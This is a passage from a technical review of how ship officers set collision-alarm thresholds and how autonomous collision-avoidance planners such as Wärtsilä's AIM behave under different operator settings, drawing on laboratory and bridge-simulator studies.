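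A neutral threshold left unchanged would have done nearly as well as the best-informed students and better than the others. Students who knew only the fault rate and the costs gained little from having a detector. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students because the calculated figures assume that people always follow the colour. The students went against it in roughly 5 to 10% of cases, which also lost them points.

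A second experiment, with 57 students, separated the effects of fault rate and false-alarm penalty. From the same starting conditions, Botzer and colleagues either raised the fault rate or cut the penalty for a false alarm from 120 points to 9. Either change lowered the optimal threshold to the same value. Students who saw predictive values lowered their threshold slightly too far when the fault rate rose, but only about a third as far as they should have when the penalty fell.

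Afterwards, many of the students said they had looked for a threshold that made them about 95% sure of one kind of event and about 85% sure of the other. They were reluctant to accept a lower figure even where the costs justified it. Botzer and colleagues suggest that the 95% figure may come from statistics courses, where it is the usual standard of significance, but none of the students mentioned this.

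If officers think the same way, they will set thresholds much too high for rare dangers. Botzer and colleagues predict, but did not test, that when fault rates are below one in 1,000, people who see predictive values would choose thresholds that detect very few faults. In the invented example, an officer who required 80% of alarms to be true would catch only about 44% of the dangers.

Botzer and colleagues report that in an older experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), people who could adjust a warning threshold moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. They still performed almost as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically. The harm from a badly placed threshold depends on the task and is not always large.

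### Whether people know which threshold helps them

Gadala and colleagues tested a question related to the factory experiment, whether people recognise a good threshold once they have worked with it. They asked 47 people, mostly students, to correct spelling mistakes with a simulated spell-checker. Each person used two versions, which made the same total number of errors. One marked every misspelling but also many correct words, and the other marked fewer correct words but missed some misspellings.

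On easy passages, the stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the more sensitive version, while the weaker editors did better with the less sensitive one. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the more sensitive version, and the stronger editors did about equally well with either. So the best threshold depended on both the editor's skill and the difficulty of the passage.

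This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Only one of the eight analyses of ability and threshold reached statistical significance, and its measure of ability came from the same editing errors as the result. The analyses that also included passage difficulty were more consistent, with three of four significant.

The 35 people who preferred one version chose the one with which they had made fewer errors no more often than chance would predict. Good spellers chose no better than the rest. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a modest ability to choose well, but it doesn't support the idea that skilled users can be relied on to find the right setting by feel.

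### Rare dangers and frequent false alarms

In *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds*, Meyer and Sheridan (2017) analysed what users need to set a threshold correctly. They identify two obstacles. Users have trouble working out the correct threshold, especially because they react strongly to false alarms, and they have trouble collecting the information the calculation requires. Meyer and Sheridan conclude that users often cannot identify the best settings and so are unlikely to choose them.

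Both obstacles appear in the invented example. An officer who changes the threshold from 10% to 1% avoids 89 false alarms per 1,000 encounters, and will probably notice the relief on the next watch. The alarm also misses two or three more dangers per 1,000 encounters. But after 300 encounters, three of them dangerous, there is still more than a one-in-three chance that it has missed none. In that case, the officer's experience so far would suggest that the new setting is simply better.

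A miss may also go unnoticed because the officer sees the other ship through the window or the other ship turns first. Hits are hard to recognise because, if an alarm leads the officer to alter course, nobody finds out how close the ships would have come.

Officers may even misjudge how often their alarms sound. Researchers for Lloyd's Register counted 163 alarms on the bridge of a cruise ship during a passage of 2 hours and 41 minutes through the Strait of Gibraltar. The officers on watch estimated 50 to 70. This was a single passage, but it was quiet, with good visibility and two officers on the bridge.

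False alarms also change how people respond to later alarms. Botzer and colleagues cite experiments by Getty and colleagues (1995), who found that people responded more slowly, and less often, when a smaller share of alarms was true. This is sensible to some extent, but an alarm that is usually false can still be informative. In the invented example with the 10% threshold, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 1% to 9%, and silence lowers it to less than 0.1%. Each alarm is therefore a good reason for an officer to look at the radar. An officer who stops looking loses the benefit of the low threshold but still hears all the false alarms.

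False alarms can also lead people to miss problems that no alarm has flagged. Gadala and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2001) on software that marks suspicious areas in breast X-rays. When the software produced more false marks, readers missed more signs of possible cancer in the areas it had left unmarked.

Other evidence favours accepting some false alarms. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports an experiment in which people responded to alerts while doing a second task. Alerts that gave four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the second task, while alerts prone to misses appeared to harm performance. This supports erring towards sensitivity, but only up to a point. When danger is rare, four false alarms per miss is a strict setting. In the invented example, the 1% threshold gives about 3.5 false alarms per miss,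 and the 10% threshold gives nearly 190.

According to Botzer and colleagues, Papastavrou and Lehto (1996) argued that operators comply more with alarms when they know what share of them are true, because they then don't take frequent false alarms as a sign that the system is broken. A bridge display could show that share next to the alarm threshold, though measuring it would take a long time if the danger is rare.

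### The limits that officers chose on six ships

Officers at sea adjust their thresholds even less than the students did. Motz, Hockel and colleagues (2009), in *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management*, recorded alarms and settings on two ferries, three container ships and a cruise ship, for an average of 19 hours each. Officers on three of the ships never changed the limits, and those on the other three rarely did, although the researchers had expected them to adjust the limits to the sea area and the visibility.

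Five ships generally used a CPA limit of 0.5 miles and TCPA limits of 6 to 15 minutes. One ferry kept both limits at zero for the whole voyage, so it had no collision alarm. An officer on another ship disabled the alarm in confined waters by setting the TCPA limit to zero. Instead of changing the limits, almost all the crews turned off the audible radar alarms from time to time, especially when entering or leaving port.

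The ships averaged 4.4 alarms an hour in the open sea, 11.8 near the coast and 16.2 in confined waters. Collision alarms were the largest group, at 31%. Many were triggered by ships that posed no danger, including, on two vessels, ships moored in a harbour behind land. The remedy was to stop the system from tracking moored ships, which makes the detector better at distinguishing danger from harmless traffic. An officer could not have solved this problem by choosing a better CPA limit.

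The officers may have never changed their settings because of the "sluggish beta" seen in the laboratory, but they may instead have been short of time, been unfamiliar with the menus, or considered the alarms useless at any value. They also had little guidance. *Setting Collision Decision Criteria (CPA/TCPA Limit)*, a page from a radar manual, tells the officer to set the "optimum values" for the type of vessel, the water area and the weather, but Motz and colleagues point to a lack of recommended limits that take such conditions into account.

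### How far the laboratory results apply to a ship

In some respects the students had an easier task than an officer. They knew the exact fault rate and penalty for each error, learned within seconds whether they were right, and had only one threshold to set. An officer has at least two, for CPA and TCPA, and nobody can say precisely what share of encounters is dangerous or how many needless alarms are worth accepting to prevent one collision. If people adjust too little in the factory experiment, there is no obvious reason to expect them to do better on a bridge.

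Danger was also much more common in the laboratory than it is at sea. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half the products were faulty, and an alarm with a d′ of 2.6 was right 90% of the time when it sounded. If only one encounter in 100 were dangerous, the same alarm with the same threshold would be right about 9% of the time. People who learned to use the alarm in the laboratory therefore did not experience the conditions that lead officers to silence theirs.

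An officer on a crewed bridge has the important advantage of evidence besides the alarm. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how well a person and an alarm can perform together if the person combines the evidence perfectly. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair reaches about 1.3. If the alarm has a d′ of only 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08, hardly better than the person alone, and someone who trusts such a poor alarm too much will do worse than without it. An officer who is already watching the traffic closely may therefore lose little by ignoring a crude CPA alarm. That reason for ignoring it doesn't apply when nobody is on watch and the alarm is what calls a remote operator.

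The effect of professional experience is harder to judge. The factory experiments tested only students, whereas ships' officers know their ships and have far more at stake than a few points. But experience can improve a threshold only if officers learn about misses as well as false alarms, and at sea they learn very little about misses.

### The case for letting users adjust

A threshold that nobody can change can still be unsafe, because the frequency of danger and the consequences of an error differ between a harbour and the open sea. An officer may know that fishing boats are gathering off a particular headland or that the ship is slow to turn with today's cargo, which a manufacturer cannot know in advance. Botzer and colleagues accept that people can move thresholds in the right direction when conditions change, and consider it reasonable to let users adjust them where they cannot be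 set automatically.

Botzer and colleagues describe a forecasting study by Lawrence, Goodwin and Fildes (2002) in which users were more satisfied when they could choose the forecasting model. Performance did not improve overall, because some users chose bad models, but those who chose accurate ones did better than people who were given the same models without a choice.

Officers' local knowledge is a stronger argument for letting them report conditions than for letting them set the CPA limit themselves. They can see that visibility has fallen, but the experiments give no reason to think they can work out how much to change the limit in response. Software could calculate that change. Motz and colleagues describe a method in which the limits depend on the type of encounter, the sea area and the visibility, and adapt to how the ships involved manoeuvre. In preliminary tests on recorded open-sea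 traffic, it produced significantly fewer collision warnings. This is an improvement only if dangerous encounters still set off an alarm, and Motz and colleagues give no figures for that.

Botzer and colleagues likewise recommend that designers derive thresholds from a model and set them automatically wherever possible. Gadala and colleagues recommend that suppliers and employers test each tool on its real users and tasks, and base their guidance on the results. For a ship, that would mean simulator trials in which dangerous encounters are much more frequent than at sea, with the results then corrected for how rare such encounters really are. A model still requires someone to decide how many false alarms one missed danger is worth, and the students in the factory experiments gave the least weight to the cost of errors.

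## Simulations of one collision-avoidance system under different settings

In the experiments on alarm thresholds, a bad setting produced a bad warning, but a person still decided how to respond. When a planner uses the setting, it directly affects how the ship turns. Weber and colleagues studied this effect in a simulator using Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), the Wärtsilä program that advises officers how to avoid collisions. They let AIM carry out its own advice and changed the operator's settings between runs. They had found few earlier studies of encounters between autonomous ships with different safety domains.

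### The simulator and the two triggers

The simulator was Wärtsilä's NTPro 5000, which reproduces a ship's bridge. Three workstations each ran a copy of AIM with its own settings, so up to three ships could sail in the same water. AIM normally suggests a manoeuvre and waits for an officer to accept it. Weber and colleagues switched on automatic acceptance, so the program always carried out its first choice.

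AIM uses the chart, the planned route, the operator's safety depth, data on other ships and a model of how its own ship turns and stops. The operator also sets a time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the four distances of the safety domain. If AIM predicts that another ship will enter the domain within the set time, it plans a detour, which replaces the planned route.

The crossing and overtaking runs paired a 169-metre container ship travelling at 20 knots with a 183-metre chemical tanker travelling at 14.5 knots. There was no wind or current, and visibility was good.

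### Changing when the software must act

AIM did not follow the pattern in the worked example near the start, where a later trigger meant a sharper turn of the same kind. An operator could learn that pattern and rely on it.

Weber and colleagues simulated three ships near Anholt, a Danish island in the Kattegat, and tested the southwest-bound ship, which had to give way, at TCPA settings of 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes. They left automatic acceptance off and recorded AIM's first suggestion, which it would otherwise have carried out on its own. The suggestions differed in kind as well as in timing and size, so someone who had watched this ship at 18 minutes could not safely have predicted what it would do at 6.

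A buoy may explain some of the difference. AIM marked it as a dangerous object, and Weber and colleagues think it probably influenced the suggestions. Shortening the trigger time also changes where the ship is when it has to act, so a buoy or shoal that did not matter at one setting can be in the way at another. The test covered only one encounter, so we cannot tell from it how often this happens.

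### Crossing with equal and unequal domains

The four crossing runs all used a TCPA setting of 12 minutes. The container ship had to give way to the tanker, the stand-on ship. In the fourth run, the container ship would have crossed 0.5 miles ahead of the tanker if neither had turned.

| Domain ahead, container ship | Domain ahead, tanker | Ships that changed course | Distance apart at each change |
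|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 miles (default) | 0.39 miles (default) | Container ship | 4.8 miles |
| 1.0 mile | 1.0 mile | Container ship | 5.4 miles |
| 1.0 mile | 2.0 miles | Both | 4.9 and 2.0 miles |
| 0.37 miles | 1.0 mile | Both, the container ship twice | Apparently 2.9, 1.7 and 0.7 miles |

In the first two runs, the container ship turned and the tanker held its course, as an operator would hope. Nearly tripling the domain moved the turning point by only 0.6 miles. This makes sense because, if the ships crossed at about a right angle, they approached each other at 24.7 knots and were 4.9 miles apart 12 minutes before the closest point. The trigger time therefore largely determined when the container ship turned, and the domain mainly affected how far it turned.

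In the third run the tanker turned too, although its only duty at that stage was to keep its course and speed. The container ship had presumably left enough room for its own 1.0-mile domain but not for the tanker's, which was twice as large.

The fourth run shows most clearly how each ship's turns can trigger turns by the other. On its original course, the container ship would have kept the tanker outside its own small domain, which reached only 0.27 miles to starboard. AIM on the container ship therefore detected no danger at first, and later switched back and forth between danger and no danger. As the ships drew closer, it consistently detected danger and turned the container ship to starboard. The new track crossed the tanker's larger domain, so AIM on the tanker made a large turn to starboard as well. With more room, the container ship turned back to port, apparently to stay near its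 planned route while keeping the tanker just outside its own domain. Weber and colleagues describe the container ship as "chasing" the tanker.

The plotted tracks suggest that the container ship first turned when the two vessels were 2.9 miles apart. If so, it turned only about seven minutes before their closest point, even though the operator had chosen a setting of 12 minutes. That setting controls when AIM must act on a danger it has identified, and AIM had not yet identified one at the 12-minute mark.

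It is unclear why the tanker turned only after the container ship had. The tanker's domain reached 1.0 mile ahead, so a ship due to cross its bow at 0.5 miles was already on course to enter it. Wärtsilä has not disclosed the algorithm, and Weber and colleagues often had to guess at the reasons for what they saw.

Each copy of AIM was keeping its own ship's domain clear, as its operator intended. But the container ship's behaviour depended on a number that someone else had entered into the tanker's system. An operator ashore who understood every setting on the container ship would still have needed to know that number.

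AIM's turns in the crossing runs could also be too small. Weber and colleagues quote a standard guide to the collision rules by Cockcroft and Lameijer, who advise a give-way ship to turn until the other vessel is on its opposite bow and then come back gradually. The turn is meant to show the other crew a different sidelight at night. AIM turned far enough to clear the domain, which may not be far enough for anyone else to notice. A larger domain makes the turn bigger but does not guarantee an obvious one. Weber and colleagues want developers to make the ship point astern of the stand-on vessel, whatever the domain.

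### Overtaking and meeting

In the overtaking runs the tanker was again the stand-on ship, and it never held its course and speed, whatever the settings.

With the default domains, the container ship came up from directly behind the tanker. Both domains were wider to starboard than to port, so the container ship could pass closer if it kept the tanker on its port side. It therefore went up the tanker's starboard side, which was the wide side of the tanker's domain. When the two were 1.8 miles apart, AIM turned the tanker to starboard, towards the overtaking ship, possibly because the tanker also needed less room with the other ship to port.

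When the container ship started further to one side, it passed to port of the tanker instead. The tanker still turned, this time because the container ship came back to starboard to rejoin its route. When the container ship's domain extended 0.37 miles ahead and the tanker's extended 2.0 miles, both ships recalculated repeatedly and finally passed at close range. Weber and colleagues tried other domains and slightly different angles of approach, and every run came out differently. A planned turn to port later in the container ship's route was enough to change the side on which it overtook.

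Mismatched settings don't explain all of these problems, because the default domains were almost identical. The program applied the same kind of domain whether its ship had to give way or stand on, so a stand-on ship could move in response to an approaching ship before Rule 17 allows it. Weber and colleagues question whether one domain suits both duties, and cite researchers who have proposed separate criteria for stand-on ships.

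In head-on encounters, every open-water run ended in a safe pass that complied with the rules, across a range of domain settings. The lopsided domain that caused trouble in overtaking helped here, because a domain that is narrower to port makes the starboard turn required by Rule 14 the easier solution. An operator who tested the software only on head-on encounters would greatly overestimate how well it performs.

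### A domain that shrinks by itself

Weber and colleagues also sent two ships towards each other with a shoal to their east. The southwest-bound ship could turn to starboard into deep water, but the northeast-bound ship had the shoal on its starboard side. In one run AIM turned the northeast-bound ship to port, which breaks Rule 14 and takes it towards the side to which the other ship should turn.

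With other domain settings, AIM obeyed Rule 14 and changed the operator's setting instead. It turned the ship to starboard and reduced the domain until the manoeuvre fitted. The researchers then put a stationary fishing boat between the route and the shoal. AIM turned to starboard again, reduced the domain further and took the ship within about 260 metres of the shallows. (The report prints this as "0.14 cables", which would be 26 metres, but it must mean nautical miles.) Weber and colleagues call such a distance very dangerous in some weather. They also say that charted depths can be more than 500 metres out of position and more than 2 metres wrong, so the ship may have had no margin.

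AIM was designed to make this reduction. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) describes the feature in the version given to navigators as an adviser. If the program cannot find a manoeuvre that meets the operator's CPA limit, it lowers the limit and notifies the operator. An officer on the bridge can read the notice and reject the manoeuvre, but with automatic acceptance the ship can begin its turn before anyone has read the notice.

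There is a reasonable case for letting software reduce the set distance, since a planner that treated 1.0 mile as absolute would have no manoeuvre left in some channels. But the person who enters 1.0 mile may think they have set a minimum, when they have only stated a preference. Two separate values would make this clear: a preferred distance that the software may reduce, and a lower one at which it must slow down or call somebody.

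The domain also gave AIM poor options. Weber and colleagues point out that the northeast-bound ship could have slowed down early and met the other ship before reaching the shoal. Or the southwest-bound ship, which had plenty of water, could have made an early and bold turn and let the northeast-bound ship carry on. A good officer might make that turn after seeing on the chart that the other ship is hemmed in. No value of the domain would have produced the turn, because the domain describes only the room to keep around the ship itself.

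### Replanning without memory

Weber and colleagues say that algorithms like AIM "have no memory". Once AIM accepts a detour, the detour becomes the planned route. The program then checks this route for dangers but keeps no record of the encounter that led to it or of which ship had to keep clear.

In one run near Anholt, a northeast-bound stand-on ship was approaching a planned turn to port while another ship came towards it from its port side. Under Rule 17, a stand-on ship that acts in a crossing should avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side. AIM selected a port turn anyway, labelled it a last-moment manoeuvre contrary to the COLREGs, and carried it out in automatic mode. The label would have helped an officer decide whether to accept the suggestion, but it had no effect on the ship in this run.

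The new route did not immediately change the stand-on ship's course or speed, so AIM on the give-way ship still detected a risk of collision and slowed the ship to let the other pass ahead. This removed the danger for the give-way ship, but AIM on the stand-on ship checked the slower vessel against the new route, found another conflict and planned another detour, which began with a turn to port. The give-way ship then had to manoeuvre again. The ships eventually passed at a satisfactory distance. Weber and colleagues repeated the encounter with other domain settings, which produced a wide variety of tracks, and judged that the ships' behaviour could be very hard to predict even in a fairly simple crossing.

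In another run, with three ships, AIM turned one ship to port and a second to starboard. On its new route, the first ship was the give-way vessel in a crossing with the second, and its program planned to pass astern. AIM on the second ship detected no encounter, because that ship's new route already avoided the others. The second ship followed its route, reached a waypoint and turned to port just as the first was carrying out its plan. Both programs had to start again. Weber and colleagues warn that, because each calculation takes time and the ships keep turning, the programs could enter a loop and never find a solution.

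AIM's underlying weakness is that it predicts another ship's movement by extending its present course and speed in a straight line. This works for a ship that holds its course, but a ship under AIM is often about to turn at a waypoint. A turning ship is even harder to predict, because its heading keeps changing and may briefly suggest a collision with a vessel that it will pass well clear of. Ships can also overshoot large turns, which can cause another ship to react.

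Weber and colleagues suggest that software should perhaps wait to react while the other ship is turning faster than a set rate. This would probably prevent many needless reactions, but it would also use up time in a close encounter, where the other ship may really be turning into danger. The rate would be another setting that somebody would have to choose carefully.

### Three ships and two kinds of software

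For the three-ship runs, Weber and colleagues used encounters that the navigators in the 2022 experiment had already sailed. The ships in the table have the same names as in that experiment.

| Place | Encounter | Shortage of room |
|---|---|---|
| Anholt | Bravo must give way to Alpha, and both must give way to Charlie | Alpha has little room to starboard |
| Fehmarn | Alpha is overtaking Bravo, and both must give way to Charlie | A prohibited military area lies to starboard of Alpha and Bravo |
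| Halland | Alpha is overtaking Charlie and meeting Bravo head-on, and Charlie must give way to Bravo | All three have little room to the east |

In each place, at least one ship must stand on for one neighbour and give way to another, a conflict the rules for two ships do not resolve. All three ships ran AIM, with TCPA settings of 12 or 18 minutes and either the default domains or larger ones reaching 1.0 mile ahead. The tracks were orderly under some combinations of settings and erratic under others.

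Another trial used the Halland encounter to test AIM against SHIPMAN, a much simpler program from the developer SEAMADE. SHIPMAN waits until another ship comes within a fixed distance, then applies the rule for that type of encounter. In a crossing, it steers for a point behind the other ship, or slows down if there is no room to turn. In a head-on meeting, it moves to starboard by a set amount and returns to its track once the other ship is abeam. A stand-on ship under SHIPMAN always holds its course and speed, which makes it easy to predict but means it will not act even when Rule 17 requires it to.

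SHIPMAN's distances are multiples of the ship's length and beam. For a ship the size of the container ship, they are roughly as follows.

| Encounter | SHIPMAN acts at | SHIPMAN aims for |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 3.7 miles | An offset of 0.36 miles to starboard |
| Overtaking | 2.7 miles | 0.29 miles to the side |
| Crossing | 2.7 miles | 0.46 miles astern |

The two programs therefore act at very different times. If two ships approach head-on at 20 and 14.5 knots, a TCPA setting of 12 minutes makes AIM act when they are 6.9 miles apart. SHIPMAN does not act until they are 3.7 miles apart, a little over six minutes before they would meet. AIM will usually act first, and SHIPMAN then responds to the encounter that remains.

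Weber and colleagues ran all six ways of mixing the programs among the three ships, first with AIM's default domains and then with the larger ones. They single out the runs with the default domains as orderly and somewhat like the tracks of human navigators. When other ships are nearby, a larger domain gives the software more reasons to react, including to ships that are already keeping clear, though a careful operator would probably have picked the larger domain.

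### The same encounters with people on the bridge

The human tracks come from the experiment Weber and colleagues published in 2022. Nineteen Swedish navigators, from final-year students to pilots, sailed the three encounters on full bridge simulators, with a person in charge of each ship. They completed ten runs without AIM and eleven with AIM as an adviser. For those eleven runs, AIM was set to a CPA of 0.5 miles and a TCPA of 24 minutes. The researchers chose 24 minutes partly so that advice would appear as soon as each run began.

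The human tracks look very orderly next to those of the automatic ships, but the experiment gives little evidence that this is because navigators know what others will do. Before each run, the navigators wrote down what they intended to do and what they expected of the others. Of their 109 predictions about other ships, 48 were right, 19 were roughly right and 42 were wrong. They still carried out their own plans, at least roughly, in 51 of 58 cases, with some adjustment along the way in 18 of those.

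So people managed without predicting each other very well. They seem to have kept to one plan and adjusted it as the others moved, whereas AIM in automatic mode replaced the plan each time. Weber and colleagues leave open whether the orderly tracks came from this flexibility or from a shared understanding of the rules. Similar training may also partly explain the orderly tracks, since all nineteen people had similar schooling, and a bridge team trained elsewhere might have surprised them more.

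AIM's first suggestion matched the navigators' own plan strongly or moderately in 40 of 55 cases. But what navigators expected another ship to do matched AIM's first suggestion for that ship in only 56 of 110 cases, even when only the type of manoeuvre had to match. An automatic ship would follow the first suggestion, so on these figures an officer who met one would have been wrong about its next move nearly half the time, somewhat more often than when a person was in charge of the other ship.

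AIM and most of the navigators approached the Halland encounter differently. AIM first suggested that Alpha turn to port to get round Charlie, while AIM on Bravo suggested a turn to starboard for the head-on meeting. If both ships had followed the advice, they might have created a new crossing encounter. The port turn can be defended as an early move away from land, since Bravo was still 12 miles away, but only one participant had thought of it. Most navigators on Alpha apparently assumed that Bravo would notice how little room Alpha and Charlie had, and would turn far enough to starboard for both. That may breach a strict reading of the collision rules, and Weber and colleagues ask whether anyone could or should program it.

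The navigators still liked AIM. They found it extremely easy to use, and one called it a "buddy" that confirmed his decision. They particularly valued a function that played a suggested manoeuvre forward on the screen to show where it would lead if the other ships held their courses. They tended to tolerate odd suggestions later if AIM's first ones matched their plans, but soon stopped taking it seriously if the early suggestions conflicted with them.

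The navigators also pointed out that AIM planned for its own ship without accounting for how other ships would have to deal with one another. All of them agreed that it lacked seamanship, although they understood that different settings would bring the advice earlier or allow more distance. AIM's list of options could include a full circle as an emergency manoeuvre, but the display did not label it as one, and some navigators took it for a serious suggestion. Navigators on stand-on ships were puzzled to get any suggestion at all, although at Fehmarn the advice was to hold course for at least 15 minutes and turn only if the other ships had done nothing.

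The navigators could choose among AIM's suggestions, change them or ignore them. Good opinions of AIM as an adviser are therefore weak evidence of how well it works when its suggestions are accepted automatically.

### A prototype in calm water

Weber and colleagues stress that Wärtsilä was still developing AIM and did not intend it for automatic use. Bad suggestions are more tolerable when an officer is expected to reject them. At that stage, Wärtsilä had not yet linked the CPA limit to the safety domain. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour may come from simple coding errors, and a later version could have corrected it.

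The simulated conditions were easier than those at sea in most respects. AIM received only AIS data because the workstations could not receive radar data, but without wind or current the AIS data were practically free of error. A planner on a real ship would have to handle the measurement errors that radar standards permit. Real conditions would probably have made the automatic ships less predictable, though a planner with radar or cameras might detect another ship's turn sooner than one that depends on AIS.

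Weber and colleagues compared the plotted tracks by eye and did not measure how orderly they were. They published no count of near misses or rule breaches for the three-ship runs. Their comparison shows that settings can change an encounter completely, but not what proportion of settings are dangerous. Performance can be judged more systematically. *MASS, COLREG, and technologies* describes bridge-simulator experiments on autonomous navigation in which lecturers in maritime simulation assessed performance against set criteria.

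The runs are also several years old, since Weber and colleagues carried out the project in 2022. Wärtsilä's *Bulgaria VTMIS* describes AIM as based on machine learning and says the company had already delivered it in December 2019 to a centre in Varna that serves Bulgarian ports. An undated Wärtsilä article, *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation*, says that only ports had used AIM so far, in their traffic management systems, and presents a connection to the ship's own chart system as a possibility. In December 2024, Wärtsilä announced that it had agreed to sell its navigation and automation business to Solix, a Swedish investment company. Neither the 2022 tracks nor these sources show how a current version of AIM would handle the same encounters.

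The more lasting findings do not depend on AIM's code. Any planner that protects only its own ship's domain can conflict with one that protects a larger domain, and any planner that assumes other ships will keep a straight course will mispredict the path of a ship whose route bends.

### Common standards and local settings

Weber and colleagues conclude that autonomous ships need clear, universally accepted standards, so that they all follow a common set of rules and algorithms that reflects how professional mariners would act. The crossing runs support this conclusion, because operators cannot predict a ship's behaviour from its settings if the result also depends on other ships' settings, which they cannot see. The report also cites a 2021 review by Porres and colleagues, which found that only 48% of the studies of artificial intelligence for collision avoidance complied with the COLREGs.

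But Weber and colleagues also argue that a safety domain must adapt to the conditions and the place rather than use fixed numbers. The 2022 report cites a study by Hörteborn and colleagues of 600,000 encounters in 36 places. In the open water off Anholt, ships kept clear an area of about 1 mile ahead and astern and 0.4 miles to each side. In the narrow Sound between Denmark and Sweden, this area was closer to a circle with a radius of 0.3 miles. A single worldwide domain would be too small for Anholt or too large for the Sound. AIM's default for open water was well below what ships kept at Anholt.

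These two demands conflict if every operator adapts alone, but much less if the authorities in each stretch of water publish the distances, so that ships meeting there use similar ones. Matching distances would not be enough, since in the overtaking runs the tanker turned towards the container ship when their domains were almost the same. A standard would also have to cover when a stand-on ship must hold its course, how large a turn must be, and how long to wait while another ship is turning. People on other ships most need to rely on this conduct, and there is less reason for it to vary with the ship or the weather.

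A common standard could still be flawed, and every ship that followed it would then make the same mistake. Weber and colleagues therefore want developers to compare their software with human navigators, on routes that include planned changes of course and speed, and in traffic where some ships have crews and others do not. Neither of their own two projects tested such mixed traffic. The 2022 team had planned to include automatic ships and navigators in the same encounters, but decided to concentrate on the navigators.

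## Two planners that operators can shape: cost weights and a choice of safe velocities

Two other planners, unlike AIM, have published algorithms, so readers can trace how a setting changes a ship's course. One scores a fixed list of manoeuvres and carries out the one with the best score, and people shape its behaviour by setting the weights used in the scoring. The other shows an operator which courses and speeds would lead to conflict and lets them choose from the rest.

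### Fifty-two simulated manoeuvres

*Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection* (Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, 2016) describes a planner that sits between the planned route and the autopilot. It can offset the autopilot's course by up to 90 degrees to port or starboard, in steps of 15 degrees. It can also order normal speed, slow ahead, stop or full reverse. The thirteen offsets and four engine orders make 52 combinations, one of which is to carry on as planned.

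For each combination, a fast simulator predicts own ship's path, including how it turns and how wind and current push it. In its basic form, the planner assumes, as AIM does, that other ships keep straight on. It scores every path, sends the combination with the best score to the autopilot, and starts again about five seconds later with new sensor data. The autopilot always steers for the planned track, so the planner only has to remove the offset to return to the route.

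The planner compares every option on its list, so it always finds the one with the lowest cost, and the number of calculations is known in advance. But the list is short, so the ship cannot choose a 20-degree turn, and the planner cannot look ahead to a turn followed by a second one. Allowing one change of manoeuvre in each path would mean simulating 52 × 52 = 2,704 paths.

### The cost function

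Each path gets a score, which Johansen and colleagues call its hazard:

H = max(C × R + κ × μ) + f + g

The planner calculates the part in brackets for every other ship at every moment of the forecast and keeps only the largest value. R is the collision risk:

R = (1 / tᵖ) × (d_safe / d)^q if d is no greater than d_safe, and 0 otherwise

Here d is the predicted distance to the other ship at a future moment, t is the time until that moment, and d_safe is the safe distance. Typical values are q = 4 and p = 1, so halving the distance makes the risk 16 times as high, and halving the time doubles it.

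C, the cost of a collision, is a weight K multiplied by the square of the two ships' relative speed, because a faster impact releases more energy. The term μ is 1 if the path breaks Rule 14 or Rule 15 and 0 otherwise, and κ is the penalty for the breach. The software counts a breach only if the other ship is within a set distance, d_cl. The term g is a grounding penalty that depends on the chart.

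The remaining term, f, is the price of departing from the plan:

f = k_P × (1 − P) + k_χ × χ² + Δ_P + Δ_χ

P is the engine order, which runs from 1 for normal speed through 0 for stop to −1 for full reverse, and χ is the course offset. Because the offset is squared, a 60-degree turn is penalised four times as heavily as a 30-degree turn. The two Δ terms penalise a change from the previous engine order or offset, which keeps the ship from constantly changing speed or course.

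| Number to tune | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|
| d_safe, safe distance | Ships count as risks from further away, and each risk costs more |
| q, distance exponent | The cost rises more steeply as the distance shrinks |
| p, time exponent | Imminent dangers count for more relative to later ones |
| K, collision weight | The planner accepts larger detours to reduce collision risk |
| κ, rule penalty | The planner accepts more cost elsewhere before it breaks Rule 14 or 15 |
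| d_cl, rule distance | The rule penalty applies at longer range |
| k_P, speed weight | The planner is less willing to slow down |
| k_χ, course weight | The planner is less willing to turn (designers set it higher for port turns) |
| Δ_P and Δ_χ, change penalties | The ship keeps to its present manoeuvre for longer |

An operator could easily overlook two consequences of the formula. Since the planner keeps only the largest risk, a path that passes five ships at the same moderate risk scores no worse than a path that passes one. Because the formula squares the relative speed, the same distance also counts very differently from one encounter to another. The container ship and tanker in the AIM simulations travel at 20 and 14.5 knots, so their relative speed is 34.5 knots when they meet head-on and 5.5 knots when one overtakes the other. The collision cost C is therefore about 39 times as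 high head-on. With q = 4, and everything else equal, the planner would rate a head-on pass at 1.0 mile as bad as an overtaking pass at 0.4 miles, even though the operator would have entered one safe distance for both.

### Who chooses the numbers

Johansen and colleagues call the choice of these numbers "critically important" and say it has economic, ethical and legal sides as well as technical ones. They do not say who should make it. They used one set of values in all their simulations, but suggest special sets for conditions such as narrow channels. They also warn that tuning can take a long time because the numbers are not completely independent, and they leave systematic tuning methods to future research.

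Their companion paper, Johansen, Cristofaro and Perez's *Ship Collision Avoidance Using Scenario-Based Model Predictive Control*, adds a control centre, on the ship or ashore, for monitoring, fault diagnosis and intervention, but does not list tuning among the centre's functions. The paper also suggests that the software could increase the safe distance automatically when another ship moves unpredictably. That is probably sensible, but the operator would then need to see both the distance in use and the one they had entered.

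The simulations show how much the planner's behaviour depends on its tuning. In one, several ships cross from starboard, and the planner turns own ship to port, passing ahead of five of them and astern of a sixth. The planner registers no breach of Rule 15 because every ship stays outside the distance at which it applies the rule. Johansen and colleagues note that with a lower penalty for reducing speed, own ship could slow down or stop and let them all pass ahead. Many officers would surely prefer that, but they would have to know to lower that penalty.

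The choice of forecasts also affects how own ship behaves. In another crowded crossing, Johansen and colleagues added forecasts in which each ship's speed was off by 1 metre per second or its direction by 3 degrees. Own ship then stopped and waited, whereas without them it had steered through the traffic.

### A small change with no effect, or a large one

This example uses invented numbers and considers only the safe distance and the cost of turning. Own ship can hold its course and pass another ship at 0.4 miles, or turn 30 degrees and pass at 1.0 mile. Holding course has a cost of (d_safe / 0.4)⁴, and turning has a cost of 10.

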